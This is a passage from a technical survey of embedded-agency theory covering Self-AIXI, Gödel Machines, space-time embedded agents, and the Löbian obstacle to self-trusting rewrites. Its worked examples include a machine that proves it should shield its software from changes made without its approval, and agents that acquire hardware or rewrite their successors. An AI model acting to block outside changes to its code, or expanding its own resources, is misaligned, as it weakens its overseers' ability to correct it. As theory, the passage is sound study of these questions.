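
The first assumption is that Self-AIXI's policy is one of the policies it considers. This raises AIXI's original problem again, and Catt and colleagues left the choice of a suitable class of policies to later work. Wyeth and colleagues supply a class that contains every policy a machine with a reflective oracle can follow, including Self-AIXI's.

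Catt and colleagues call the second assumption "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the agent must not be much further from optimal after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. They conjecture that this holds except in unusual cases. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives a counterexample. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

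Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.9, and drowning is worth 0. AIXI jumps in, because its formula assumes that it will make the best choice once it is in the water. Self-AIXI jumps only if it is more than 90% sure that it will swim. If it is 80% sure, jumping has an expected value of 0.8, so it stays. It would have swum, since swimming is the better choice once it is in the water, but it doesn't learn this because it never jumps.

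*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) removes the problematic assumptions by having Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability ε. It proves that this version becomes approximately optimal in the long run. In the island example, the agent would eventually jump in by accident, find itself swimming, and raise its estimate. But it would also keep taking random actions in the water. If 2% of its actions are random, split equally between swimming and sinking, it sinks on about one jump in a hundred.

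Self-AIXI does less planning than AIXI, but its environment does not impose this reduction. Its predictions still average over all the policies and environments in its classes, and the environment does not change until the computation is finished.

### Actions that go wrong

An agent that doesn't assume it will always choose well has an advantage when something interferes with its actions. Wyeth discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It does not predict its later actions, so it cannot learn that they will go wrong.

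Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, applies a reflective oracle to the joint history of actions and observations, and plans only one step ahead. It can learn from experience how it behaves in the rooms and account for the resulting loss before it enters. In the magnet example, an agent that had learned how little reward it would get with a scrambled program would take the detour, as it would under Orseau and Ring's space-embedded formula.

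Wyeth acknowledges a trade-off between this caution and the self-trust that the island example requires. He tried to prove that an agent of this kind acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain it will keep choosing by the same rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

His model of interference is also more limited than Orseau and Ring's. A separate function may change an action after the agent has chosen it, as radiation might do to the robot, but nothing can slow, interrupt or corrupt the agent's calculation of its next choice.

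### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from November 2025, applies self-prediction to worlds with several agents. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including how the agent, its environment and any other agents behave and learn. Self-AIXI has separate priors over the agent and its world, so it initially treats the two as independent. A prior over universes can link them, so an agent's actions may be evidence about other agents that resemble it.

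A prior that favours short programs makes such links more likely. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long. A universe with two copies of it might need 1,020 bits, with the extra 20 telling it to run the program twice. A universe that pairs the agent with an unrelated program of the same length needs 2,000 bits, so each such universe has far less weight. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible unrelated opponents, and together they outweigh the copy by about a million to one.

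Suppose the agent then plays a game with two moves, and an unrelated opponent would match its move half the time. Each match doubles the odds that the opponent is a copy. After 22 matches in a row, the odds are about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The agent expects the next move to match with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 90%.

This expectation can change what the agent does in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent treats its own move as evidence about the other player's, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting has one of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so it cooperates. An agent that follows causal decision theory treats the other player's move as independent of its own. It defects, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whichever move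 the other player makes.

The main result on behaviour requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agents' hypotheses include the actual universe. The agents then come to play approximately what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent takes, because the agents' predictions converge only along the history that actually happens.

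*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to satisfy the condition for a class that includes all computable universes. Its universal agents therefore have the same unlimited computation as reflective AIXI. A universe in the class may describe an agent that learns slowly or makes errors, but the ideal agent's deliberation takes no time in that universe. The framework can represent how an agent's choice affects its beliefs about others, but not the effect of spending an extra hour on the choice.

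### When thinking has a cost

In the Heating Up game, which Wyeth takes from Nate Soares's criticism of AIXI, an agent's computation can reduce its reward. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can try to crack the box open and take all ten, which requires an enormous calculation. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent's hardware, the box destroys the prizes. Soares argues that AIXI could never consider that thinking longer would heat the box, because it does not model itself as a program running on hardware.

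Wyeth finds the example weak because a practical approximation of AIXI that controlled which calculations its hardware performed would learn their effects, including heat. This defence applies only to the approximation, whose hardware produces heat and whose environment limits how much it can calculate before the box destroys the prizes. The ideal agent completes the calculation without producing heat.

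Wyeth no longer thinks that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computation. An agent with AIXI's power does not need a calculator or scratch paper, so the theory cannot explain when an agent should use them. He studies how an embedded agent with unlimited computation should act because he hopes this problem is easier and thinks that some difficulties, such as interference with an agent's code, do not depend on computational limits.

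He concedes that the problem may not be well defined. Any agent in a universe with limited computation must itself have limited computation, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents might not describe any possible agent. A theorist could instead study what behaviour agents approach as their computing power increases, but the answer may depend on how fast that power grows relative to the environment's.

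## What an agent can optimise when the environment runs it

Unlike an agent with unlimited computing power, a real agent might gain a great deal from a faster computer, and it can often get one because its computer is an object in the world. A robot could move to a cooler room where its processor runs faster, or it could order a second processor. Orseau and Ring regard the ability to make such improvements as an advantage of having the environment run the agent. Their value equation ranks initial programs by the futures that the environment is likely to produce from them, so a program gets credit for improving the device that runs it. They claim that AIXI, AIXI-tl and the Gödel Machine, as currently defined, can neither predict nor control such effects.

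"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" makes a similar claim about code. An agent whose program is stored in the environment can foresee that people will update the program, while AIXI, AIXI-tl and the Gödel Machine cannot do so "even in principle". The paper supports each claim with a sentence and a footnote, but no proof. Both claims are right about AIXI and largely right about AIXI-tl, but too strong about the Gödel Machine.

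### Three programs for one machine

An example invented for illustration shows how much the first claim can matter. An agent solves puzzles, each of which takes 100 computation steps. Time passes in ticks, and the machine starts at 10 steps per tick. The utility u is 1 in any tick in which the agent finishes a puzzle and 0 in any other. The weight γ is 1/100 for each of the first 100 ticks and 0 afterwards, so a program's value is the expected share of those ticks in which it finishes a puzzle. The designers can choose between three programs:

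- Program A only solves puzzles.
- Program B spends the first 20 ticks altering the machine, which then runs at 50 steps per tick.
- Program C spends the first 10 ticks on a change that raises the speed to 100 steps per tick but destroys the agent with probability p.

If the environment runs the agent, A finishes a puzzle every 10 ticks, so its value is 0.10. B has 80 ticks left after the alteration and finishes a puzzle every second tick, which gives 40 puzzles and a value of 0.40. C survives with probability 1 − p and then finishes a puzzle in each of the remaining 90 ticks, so its value is 0.90(1 − p). C is better than B when p is below 5/9, or about 56%.

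A becomes the best program if the agent runs on a separate machine with a fixed speed of 10 steps per tick. B and C cannot make that machine faster, and C cannot destroy it. B only loses 20 ticks of work and finishes 8 puzzles, while C loses 10 ticks and finishes 9.

AIXI's environment waits while the agent computes, so any program can finish a puzzle in every tick that it does not spend on something else. The values for all three arrangements are as follows:

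| Program | Environment waits for the agent | Shared clock, speed fixed at 10 steps | Environment runs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90(1 − p) |

*Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, by Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, is about the difference between the first two arrangements. It models the agent and the environment as two finite-state machines that move in step, so the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks. It distinguishes adaptation, which means finding a better action, from self-improvement, which means finding the same action sooner. Self-improvement has no benefit if the environment waits. For example, a program D might spend 10 ticks rewriting its own code so that each puzzle takes 50 steps instead of 100. It would finish 18 puzzles to A's 10 on a shared clock, but 90 to A's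 100 if the environment waited.

With a shared clock, an agent therefore benefits from faster software. In the framework of Zimmermann and colleagues, however, the agent's machine still takes exactly one step per cycle, so the agent cannot speed up its hardware. It could do so only if its actions could affect the machine.

Whether an upgrade is worthwhile also depends on the weights. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, A narrowly beats C even if C's change is perfectly safe, because A finishes its first puzzle at tick 10, and that tick weighs as much as all later ticks combined.

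### Programs that are too long

The optimal program must also fit within the length limit l̃. Suppose A is 400 bits long, B is 900 and C is 1,200, and that p is 0.3, which gives C a value of 0.63. If l̃ is 1,500 bits, C is the best. If l̃ is 1,000, C is too long and B is the best. If l̃ is 500, only A fits, and the best achievable value drops to 0.10, although the environment would still reward either upgrade.

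However, l̃ limits only the program the designers write. A 450-bit program, E, might contain little more than the location of a repair manual on the same disk. If E spends 30 ticks copying B's instructions from the manual and 20 ticks carrying them out, it has 50 ticks left at the higher speed. It finishes 25 puzzles for a value of 0.25, which beats A. Copying the instructions makes E longer than 500 bits, but the definition allows this. Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agent on a separate machine could not do the same, because its memory may never exceed l̃.

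### Changes that other people make

The second claim is about changes that the agent does not make itself. Suppose that at the start of tick 21, engineers will replace the puzzle-solving code with a version that needs only 10 steps per puzzle. A finishes 2 puzzles before the replacement and one in every tick after it, so its value rises to 0.82. B finishes its alteration when the new code arrives, so the alteration is unnecessary, and B's value is 0.80. The extra speed does not help, because a second puzzle in the same tick earns nothing. If the engineers cannot restore a destroyed agent, C's value is still 0.90(1 − p), which exceeds A's only if p is below about 9%.

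An agent that can predict the effects of its own alterations but not the engineers' visit may therefore choose badly. If p is 1/2, it will prefer C, with a value of 0.45, to B, with 0.40. Continuing to solve puzzles would have given it 0.82.

AIXI can predict that engineers will arrive and that a screen will report a successful update, but it cannot represent the update as a change to itself, for the same reason that it walks past the magnet. AIXI-tl's definition includes no way for anyone to add candidate programs to its list after set-up.

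The Gödel Machine is a partial exception because its designers could let outsiders submit new code for it to check, as Orseau and Ring acknowledge in a footnote. In the puzzle example, the new code would arrive as an ordinary input. If the machine's axioms included the fact that the engineers were coming, it could foresee the update to its own code and prove that altering its hardware first would be a waste of time.

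Orseau and Ring call this a restricted form of external modification because the engineers must first get the machine's agreement. Whether a Gödel Machine could also foresee changes it cannot refuse depends on how its definition covers hardware.

### Faster hardware for a Gödel Machine

Orseau and Ring cite *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), in which Schmidhuber sees no reason why the Gödel Machine should not augment its own hardware. In his example, a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years might prove that it will get more total reward if it spends 10 of them building faster hardware from the physical resources of its environment. These are the same proportions as for program C. If the machine gets no reward while it builds, the upgrade increases its total reward as long as it raises the reward per year by more than a ninth. The machine would do this by rewriting its software into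 a program that builds the hardware and then uses it.

Schmidhuber also notes that his utility function accounts for actions that extend the machine's expected lifespan. In one of his examples, a robot needs at least a litre of petrol per hour and earns a reward in proportion to how long it lives. It dies after at most 100 years, or sooner if its tank runs dry or it falls off a cliff. An empty tank ends the robot's computation as well as its movement, so the environment determines how long the robot can think, and a Gödel Machine can plan accordingly.

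A fixed rule can describe a machine that changes, which answers the objection that F, the rule by which the machine's state changes, is built into the hardware and never changes. The rule of the Game of Life is also fixed, yet a glider can wreck a computer made of its cells. Because F takes the environment's state as an input along with the machine's own, it could specify that the machine carries out one instruction per cycle in a warm room and two in a cold one.

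The restriction comes from details that Schmidhuber adds. The environment can change the machine's input only when the software requests it, and his examples of hardware axioms give the environment no part in how the rest of the machine's state changes. Under these rules, the machine could use a new computer only as an external tool, sending it problems and reading the answers. Its own software would run no faster.

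#### What a tool can do

An agent on a separate machine can gain as much from better hardware as an embedded one, provided that it can hand over the work. Suppose the puzzle-solving agent stays on its fixed machine and builds a second computer, and that puzzles solved by the second computer also count. If building it takes B 20 ticks and the new computer runs at 50 steps per tick, B again has a value of 0.40. The programs within AIXI-tl can also gain this way, even though nothing can change the limits t̃ and l̃ on their own computation.

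The two kinds of agent still differ in how they treat risk. If C's attempt fails, it now destroys only the second computer. The agent goes back to solving puzzles at 10 steps per tick and finishes 9 of them. C's value becomes

0.90(1 − p) + 0.09p,

which is higher than B's when p is below about 62%, compared with 56% for the embedded agent. Between these two figures, an agent that wrongly believed its own program to be safe would make the wrong choice. At p = 0.6, it would choose C and expect 0.414. Its true expected value would be 0.36, which is less than the 0.40 it would have had from B.

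#### Moving to a new processor

To run its own software on the new computer, a Gödel Machine would need hardware axioms for that computer. It can replace its axioms, but Schmidhuber requires a proof from the old axioms that the replacement is useful. The original axioms must therefore describe the environment's physics well enough to establish how the new processor will run the machine's program. A designer who knew only that the environment followed some computable probability distribution could not supply such axioms. In his example of the 100-year machine, Schmidhuber assumes axioms that restrict how the environment can behave, but he does not specify them.

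### Hardware that makes mistakes

A Gödel Machine on error-prone hardware challenges Orseau and Ring's claim about code more directly. If its axioms give the probability of each kind of hardware error, the machine can reason about damage to its own software.

For example, suppose the machine works near a strong magnet, and each stored copy of its software has an independent 10% chance of corruption. Intact software will earn 100 and corrupted software will earn nothing, so with one copy the machine expects to earn 90. It could instead rewrite itself to keep three copies and restore the software from whichever two agree, which would reduce its earnings by 2. This fails only if at least two copies are corrupted, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The expected total is then 97.2 − 2 = 95.2. The machine can prove from its axioms that the rewrite raises its expected earnings,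 so it will protect its software against changes the magnet would make without its approval.

The machine also runs its proof checker on this hardware so, as Schmidhuber accepts, no theorem is certain. The machine can at best establish that a statement is true with some probability, and its proof checking has to account for this. He describes extending the method in this way as straightforward, but his global optimality theorem assumes consistent axioms and a valid proof of the target theorem, and he does not restate it for hardware that makes mistakes.

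Even a low error rate could be serious. If the checker wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, and the searcher submitted a billion bad proofs over the machine's lifetime, about a thousand would pass. The first of these might replace the software, including the proof searcher that could have corrected the mistake, with something useless.

Orseau and Ring therefore have better support for their claim about the current definition of the Gödel Machine than for the words "even in principle". In its basic form, with reliable hardware and inputs on request, the machine cannot represent an outsider overwriting its code. The probabilistic form can, but Schmidhuber only sketches that form. If the Gödel Machine is as loosely formalised as Orseau told MIRI, it is also hard to prove what it could never do.

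### Estimating the value of an upgrade

An agent may be able to represent an upgrade but be unable to estimate its value. Hibbard points out in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that an agent with limited resources cannot use them to calculate what it would do with greater resources. It could try to simulate its faster self slowly, but the environment would keep changing while the simulation ran.

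His solution is for the agent to learn the value of upgrades from experience:

1. For each past action, the agent adds up the utilities that followed it, with less weight on later ones, and scales the total to allow for the steps it has not yet seen.
2. It adds these totals to its history, as if they were further observations.
3. It looks for a program that explains the whole extended history, including the totals.
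4. It uses that program to predict the total for each action it could take next, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the weight halves at each step. The agent once installed extra memory, and the utilities from that step onwards were 0, 1 and 1. The weighted sum is 0 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75. Three utilities of 1 would give 1.75, and an endless series of 1s would give 2, so the agent multiplies 0.75 by 2/1.75 and records about 0.86. Three ordinary steps with a utility of 0.25 each would give 0.5 after the same scaling. If the agent's model attributes the difference to the extra memory, it will predict a high total for installing more.

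This agent still has separate actions and observations, but unlike AIXI it does not assume that it will keep choosing the same way. It looks only one action ahead, and its predictions can reflect any change in the agent that has affected past totals. Hibbard cites Orseau and Ring's paper for the idea that such changes include the way the agent is embedded in its environment.

He uses chess to show that the effect of greater resources can be predictable. An earlier study of chess programs found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a program searches and how well it plays. A designer can use that relation to predict how well an improved program will play before building it.

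Zimmermann and colleagues measured something similar in a small simulation. They generated 500 random environments and 100,000 random agents of each size, from two to eight internal states. For each agent, they found the environment in which it fell furthest short of the best possible score, and took the agent with the smallest shortfall as the best of its size. The best agent's shortfall decreased with size, but each extra state eventually helped less than the one before. The result is preliminary, and the agents did not choose their own size, but an agent would need to know a curve like this to decide when to stop adding hardware.

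An agent cannot reliably judge from its own experience whether an upgrade is dangerous. An agent that has survived five changes like program C's has seen five successes and no failures, whatever the value of p. If p is 0.5, about one agent in 32 will survive all five, and the change will look safe from its own record. To estimate p, the agent would have to observe what happened to other machines or understand why the change is dangerous.

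### A proof in either direction

A theorist could refute Orseau and Ring's claim about the Gödel Machine by showing formally how to translate any space-time-embedded agent into a Gödel Machine. The first part of the translation is easy if the environment is deterministic. The machine's state s would be the contents of the agent's memory, Env would be everything else, and F would be the part of the environment's rule that determines the memory's next contents. For a square of cells in the Game of Life, F would be the game's rule. An upgrade, a repair and a destructive glider would all be ordinary applications of F. The machine would lose its protected clock and its control over when inputs arrive.

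The second part is to prove that such a machine still improves itself. In the translation, the environment could alter the proof checker, the finished proof and *switchprog* before the switch takes place, whereas nothing outside the machine can do so in the original. A replacement for the global optimality theorem would have to give a minimum probability that a rewrite actually raises expected utility, based on how often the environment damages the machine. If that probability stayed high over the machine's lifetime in realistic environments, the claim that a Gödel Machine cannot predict or control such alterations would be false.

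Proving Orseau and Ring right would require an environment in which a program like B has a higher value than one like A. The theorem would then state that no Gödel Machine that starts with A's software ever rewrites it into something like B's, even if its axioms are true and strong enough to prove that B is better. Without the condition on the axioms, the machine might fail only because it lacked a proof, which Schmidhuber already admits can happen. The puzzles would also have to be ones the agent cannot hand over to a second computer, since otherwise a tool would give the machine the same benefit. Neither Schmidhuber nor Orseau and Ring offer a theorem of either kind.

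## Who makes the choice: self-reference and the agent's own reasoning

In the puzzle example, program B could be the best choice without containing a proof that it was. Under the 2012 definition, someone outside the agent compares the candidates and picks the one with the highest value. An agent that writes its own next version has to make the comparison itself, with the same reasoning that its successor will use.

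### Selection from outside

Orseau and Ring point out that every computation an embedded agent performs affects its environment. An agent that calculates the consequences of its actions must therefore account for the effects of that calculation too, which makes the problem circular. Suppose a thermostat's chip is next to its sensor and warms the sensor slightly with every million steps it runs. To predict the next reading, the thermostat must predict how many steps it will run, including the steps needed to make this prediction.

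Orseau and Ring say that their framework "circumvents this issue entirely". If the thermostat gets stuck on its own prediction, the room ends up cold, which lowers the thermostat's value. The best program deals with self-reference only as far as doing so raises its value. A program that ignores the chip's heat, and so reads slightly too high, could achieve a higher value than one that corrects the error but decides a minute late.

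They also conclude that genuine choice belongs only to the processes that define an agent's initial bits, such as the programmers, because the agent's decisions result from what the environment computes from those bits. But the programmers are part of the environment too, so the agent ultimately comes from the environment's initial conditions.

That last point weakens the programmers' special status. If they can make a genuine choice even though the environment computes them, so can an agent that writes its successor. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) starts from this case. Orseau and Ring said that their equation represents the goal of people trying to build general intelligence. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it equally represents the goal of a self-improving agent deciding what its next version should be.

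### Choosing a successor from inside

AIXI never has to show that its future versions will choose well, because its formula assumes that they will. An embedded agent's future self is just another part of the environment, so, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares the agent's goals and keeping the agent's own goals the same.

Fallenstein and Soares reduce the problem to one step, in which the agent makes a single observation o and takes a single action a. The action includes the internal state in which the agent leaves itself, so rewriting its code, moving a robot arm and leaving its code alone are all choices of the same kind. The action's expected utility, EU(o, a), is between 0 and 1. The agent has a definition of EU in the language of set theory but need not be able to calculate it. A definition can be enough to compare expected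 utilities, just as we can prove that 3¹⁰⁰⁰ is larger than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ without calculating either number.

The agent has three parts:

- The fallback policy, π_fb, gives a default action for each observation. It might be "do nothing".
- The suggester looks for something better. It submits an action a with a formal proof that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)), which is the target theorem.
- The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise it takes the fallback action.

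Nobody has to trust the suggester fully, even if it is very clever. The proofs use some formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, because it either takes the fallback action or has a proof that its action is at least as good. The agent will need the same argument to approve a successor of its own kind.

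### The proof that a rewrite is safe

Suppose the suggested action would give the agent a new policy, π′. The agent then makes a new observation o′ with probability P′(o′), unless what Fallenstein and Soares call the "Cartesian boundary" between agent and environment breaks down first. This happens with probability P′(∗). After a breakdown, the agent no longer behaves like something that makes an observation and carries out the action its policy prescribes. The magnet that scrambles a robot's program is an example. If EU′∗ is the expected utility after a breakdown, and EU′ is the expected utility of actions at the next step, then

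EU(o, a) = P′(∗) EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′) EU′(o′, π′(o′)),

where the sum runs over all possible next observations.

The new policy also has a suggester, a verifier and a fallback policy, π′_fb, and it checks proofs in a theory T′. The agent can show that the rewrite is safe as follows:

1. It proves that the rewrite would be good enough even if the successor only ever used its fallback policy. The expected utility would then be at least that of the agent's present fallback action.
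2. It inspects the successor's code and proves that, whatever the successor observes, it will either take its fallback action or have a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good.
3. It concludes that the successor's action really will be at least as good as the successor's fallback action.
4. It combines the first and third results to get the target theorem, and the verifier accepts the rewrite.

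For example, suppose a thermostat's present fallback action is worth 0.60. After the rewrite there is a 5% chance of a breakdown, which is worth 0, a 50% chance of a cold reading and a 45% chance of a warm one. The new fallback policy would be worth 0.7 in the cold and 0.6 in the warm, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.62. This exceeds 0.60, which is enough for the first step. If the successor later finds an action worth 0.9 in the cold, the total rises to 0.72. The present agent only has to know that the successor will never replace its fallback action with a worse one, and does not have to foresee the better action.

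Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of trust Vingean reflection. An agent relies on its future self to pursue its goals, even though it cannot predict exactly what that self will do. A driver who plans a route to a new city, but not each step after arriving, relies on a future self in the same way.

The third step of the proof needs an extra assumption, because a proof that a statement is provable is not yet a proof that it is true. Fallenstein and Soares therefore add a trust axiom, which has to hold for every statement φ(n) about a number n:

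T proves: for every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true.

There are only finitely many observations and actions, so the agent can number them and apply the axiom to the statement "this action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action".

### Why a theory cannot trust itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents the agent from keeping the same theory (T′ = T) when it rewrites itself. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the trust axiom becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to T being consistent. No consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so the trust axiom would make T inconsistent. T would then prove every statement, including that every rewrite is safe.

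Löb's theorem, from 1955, sharpens this by applying to one statement at a time. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's in four steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency.
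4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. The assumption that φ is false therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

A theory can thus prove its own soundness only for statements that it can already prove. For the thermostat, T would have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action, which would make the new fallback policy the worst possible.

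If the agent uses plain ZFC, without the trust axiom, it avoids the contradiction but cannot take the third step of the safety proof, so it cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. The agent can still approve a successor that follows a fixed rule, because it can examine the rule's actions without relying on anyone's proofs.

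Limiting the length of proofs does not alone prevent self-fulfilling proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which Critch published in 2019, to programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof, no longer than some limit k, that its opponent will cooperate. When such a program plays against its own copy, the statement it tries to prove is true only if the search succeeds. For large enough k, the search succeeds and both copies cooperate. The result is good in this case, but self-fulfilling proofs can also lead to bad results.

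### The button that is never pressed

Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent whose goal is to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same situation at the next step. Its fallback policy is to press.

The agent considers waiting. At the next step, it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is still just as good. Because it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that it will eventually press the button in either case, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

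In the formal version, pressing has a utility of 1, and waiting has the same utility as whatever the agent's own policy chooses:

EU(press) = 1 and EU(wait) = EU(the agent's choice).

With the trust axiom, the agent can prove that EU(wait) ≥ 1, and the verifier accepts. Once the agent chooses to wait, the second equation only equates the value of waiting with itself, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.

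An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it takes its fallback action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the procrastination paradox in ZFC, and warn that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The paradox also affects some agents that don't use formal proofs. To avoid the Löbian obstacle, Paul Christiano and others designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox affects it in almost the same form. According to the Alignment Forum discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, agents with reflective oracles fail too. One participant thinks one could probably prove that such agents act optimally if later rewards count for less.

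### Seven rewrites

The simplest way to avoid the obstacle is to use a weaker theory after each rewrite. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ is ZFC plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is left with ZFC and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

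A designer could start with T₁₀₀₀ instead, but an agent that rewrote itself once a second would use up a thousand levels in under 17 minutes. The designer also has to believe that the stronger theories are consistent. Fallenstein and Soares can show this if they assume that ZFC is consistent with an added axiom that a very large infinite set exists. They don't find this solution particularly satisfactory.

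### An infinite sequence

For unlimited rewrites, the agent needs an infinite sequence of theories, each of which trusts the next. One might require each theory to prove that everything the next one proves is true. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that such theories, if consistent, have only nonstandard models, which means that any structure in which their axioms hold must contain extra "numbers" besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such a theory might prove that the agent presses the button at some step n when n can only be one of the extra numbers, so in ordinary time the agent never presses it. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote up the result after a workshop in December 2013 and calls it the Procrastination Theorem.

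At the same workshop, Fallenstein and Christiano found a sequence that proves no false statements. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013), defines each theory Tₙ as ordinary arithmetic plus one axiom:

If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Whether a particular number encodes such a proof can be checked mechanically. T₁₂ can prove that 12 does not, and therefore that T₁₃ is consistent. T₁₃ does the same with 13. This works for every number if ZFC is consistent, but ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that it does, because that would require proving that ZFC is consistent. If it could, Fallenstein notes, the first theory would be inconsistent by an argument like Löb's.

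Each theory proves only that the next is consistent, which is less than the trust axiom requires. This is enough for claims about every time step that a program can check one step at a time. Suppose T₁₃ proved that the agent never destroys the world, but the agent destroyed it at step 500. By calculating the first 500 steps, T₁₃ could also prove that the agent did destroy the world, contradicting its first proof. T₁₂ proves that T₁₃ is consistent, so it can rule out this case and show that T₁₃'s conclusion is true.

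The same argument doesn't work for the statement that the agent will eventually press the button. If the agent never presses it, no finite calculation can show this, so even a consistent theory could prove that it will. An agent that uses this sequence can trust its successors never to destroy the world, but it cannot rely on their proofs that they will eventually press the button.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to expected utility by using weights γₜ with a finite sum, as Orseau and Ring do. The modified target theorem says that the new action's total weighted utility is at least that of the fallback action. They rewrite this as a claim about all pairs of times T and T′:

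(new action's utility up to T) + (all the weight after T) ≥ (fallback action's utility up to T′).

If the utilities, the weights and their sum are computable rational numbers, a program can check each pair, so the claim has the required form. They outline how this leads to a safety proof like their earlier one, but do not give the details.

The button example shows how the weights help. Suppose they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent earns a utility of 1 at every step from when it presses the button. If it waits at the first step, it has earned nothing by then, and the remaining weight is 1/2. If it presses at once, it earns 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 in the first two steps. The claim that waiting is just as good therefore fails for T = 1 and T′ = 2, so a theory that proves only true statements cannot prove it.

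The theories in the sequence become weaker, since each one proves something that the next cannot. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. So the agent does not use up its theory the way it does when it starts with T₇.

### The obstacle for the Gödel Machine

A Gödel Machine also rewrites itself only after finding a proof, and otherwise continues as a Gödel Machine. Fallenstein and Soares find that it encounters the obstacle in two ways.

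When a Gödel Machine considers rewriting itself into another Gödel Machine with the same axioms, it cannot prove that the new verifier will accept only true theorems. It could limit itself to successors with weaker axioms, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

The machine also has to prove that switching is strictly better than continuing with its present software. It cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it cannot rule out that the present software will later find a contradiction and use it to "prove" that some arbitrary rewrite is an improvement. That rewrite might, by luck, install the best possible policy, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can never prove that any action is strictly better than continuing.

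This conclusion is too broad, because delay can cause losses that even the best policy cannot recover. In Schmidhuber's lever example, the machine permanently loses a reward of 1 for every further step of set-up. It can prove this without assuming that its own axioms are trustworthy, and it can prove how much a plain lever-pressing program will earn. It could not prove the same about a program that pressed the lever and also kept using the same axioms to search for rewrites, because that program might accept a bad rewrite. The machine can therefore switch to pressing the lever, but only by giving up further self-improvement or weakening its axioms.

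### Later work on self-trust

Hibbard doubts that proofs give an agent much advantage. An agent must assume prior probabilities for its environment and for the reliability of its memory. He considers these assumptions arbitrary, so he sees a proof about the environment that relies on them as no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about source code. They expect self-improving agents to use it when they need very high confidence in a successor.

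Some researchers have kept formal logic but weakened what the agent has to believe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) uses assertibility, which roughly means that the agent is entitled to assert a statement. This lets one agent accept another's judgement that a particular action is allowed. Self-modification is harder, because the agent must approve every judgement that its successor might make. The paper suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

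*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) defines logics of belief and knowledge in which Löb's theorem is not derivable. Agents using these logics have consistent beliefs and good evidence for each one, but they do not always know whether they know something. They also lack general confidence in their own beliefs. This avoids the contradiction, but the proof that a rewrite is safe relies on such confidence.

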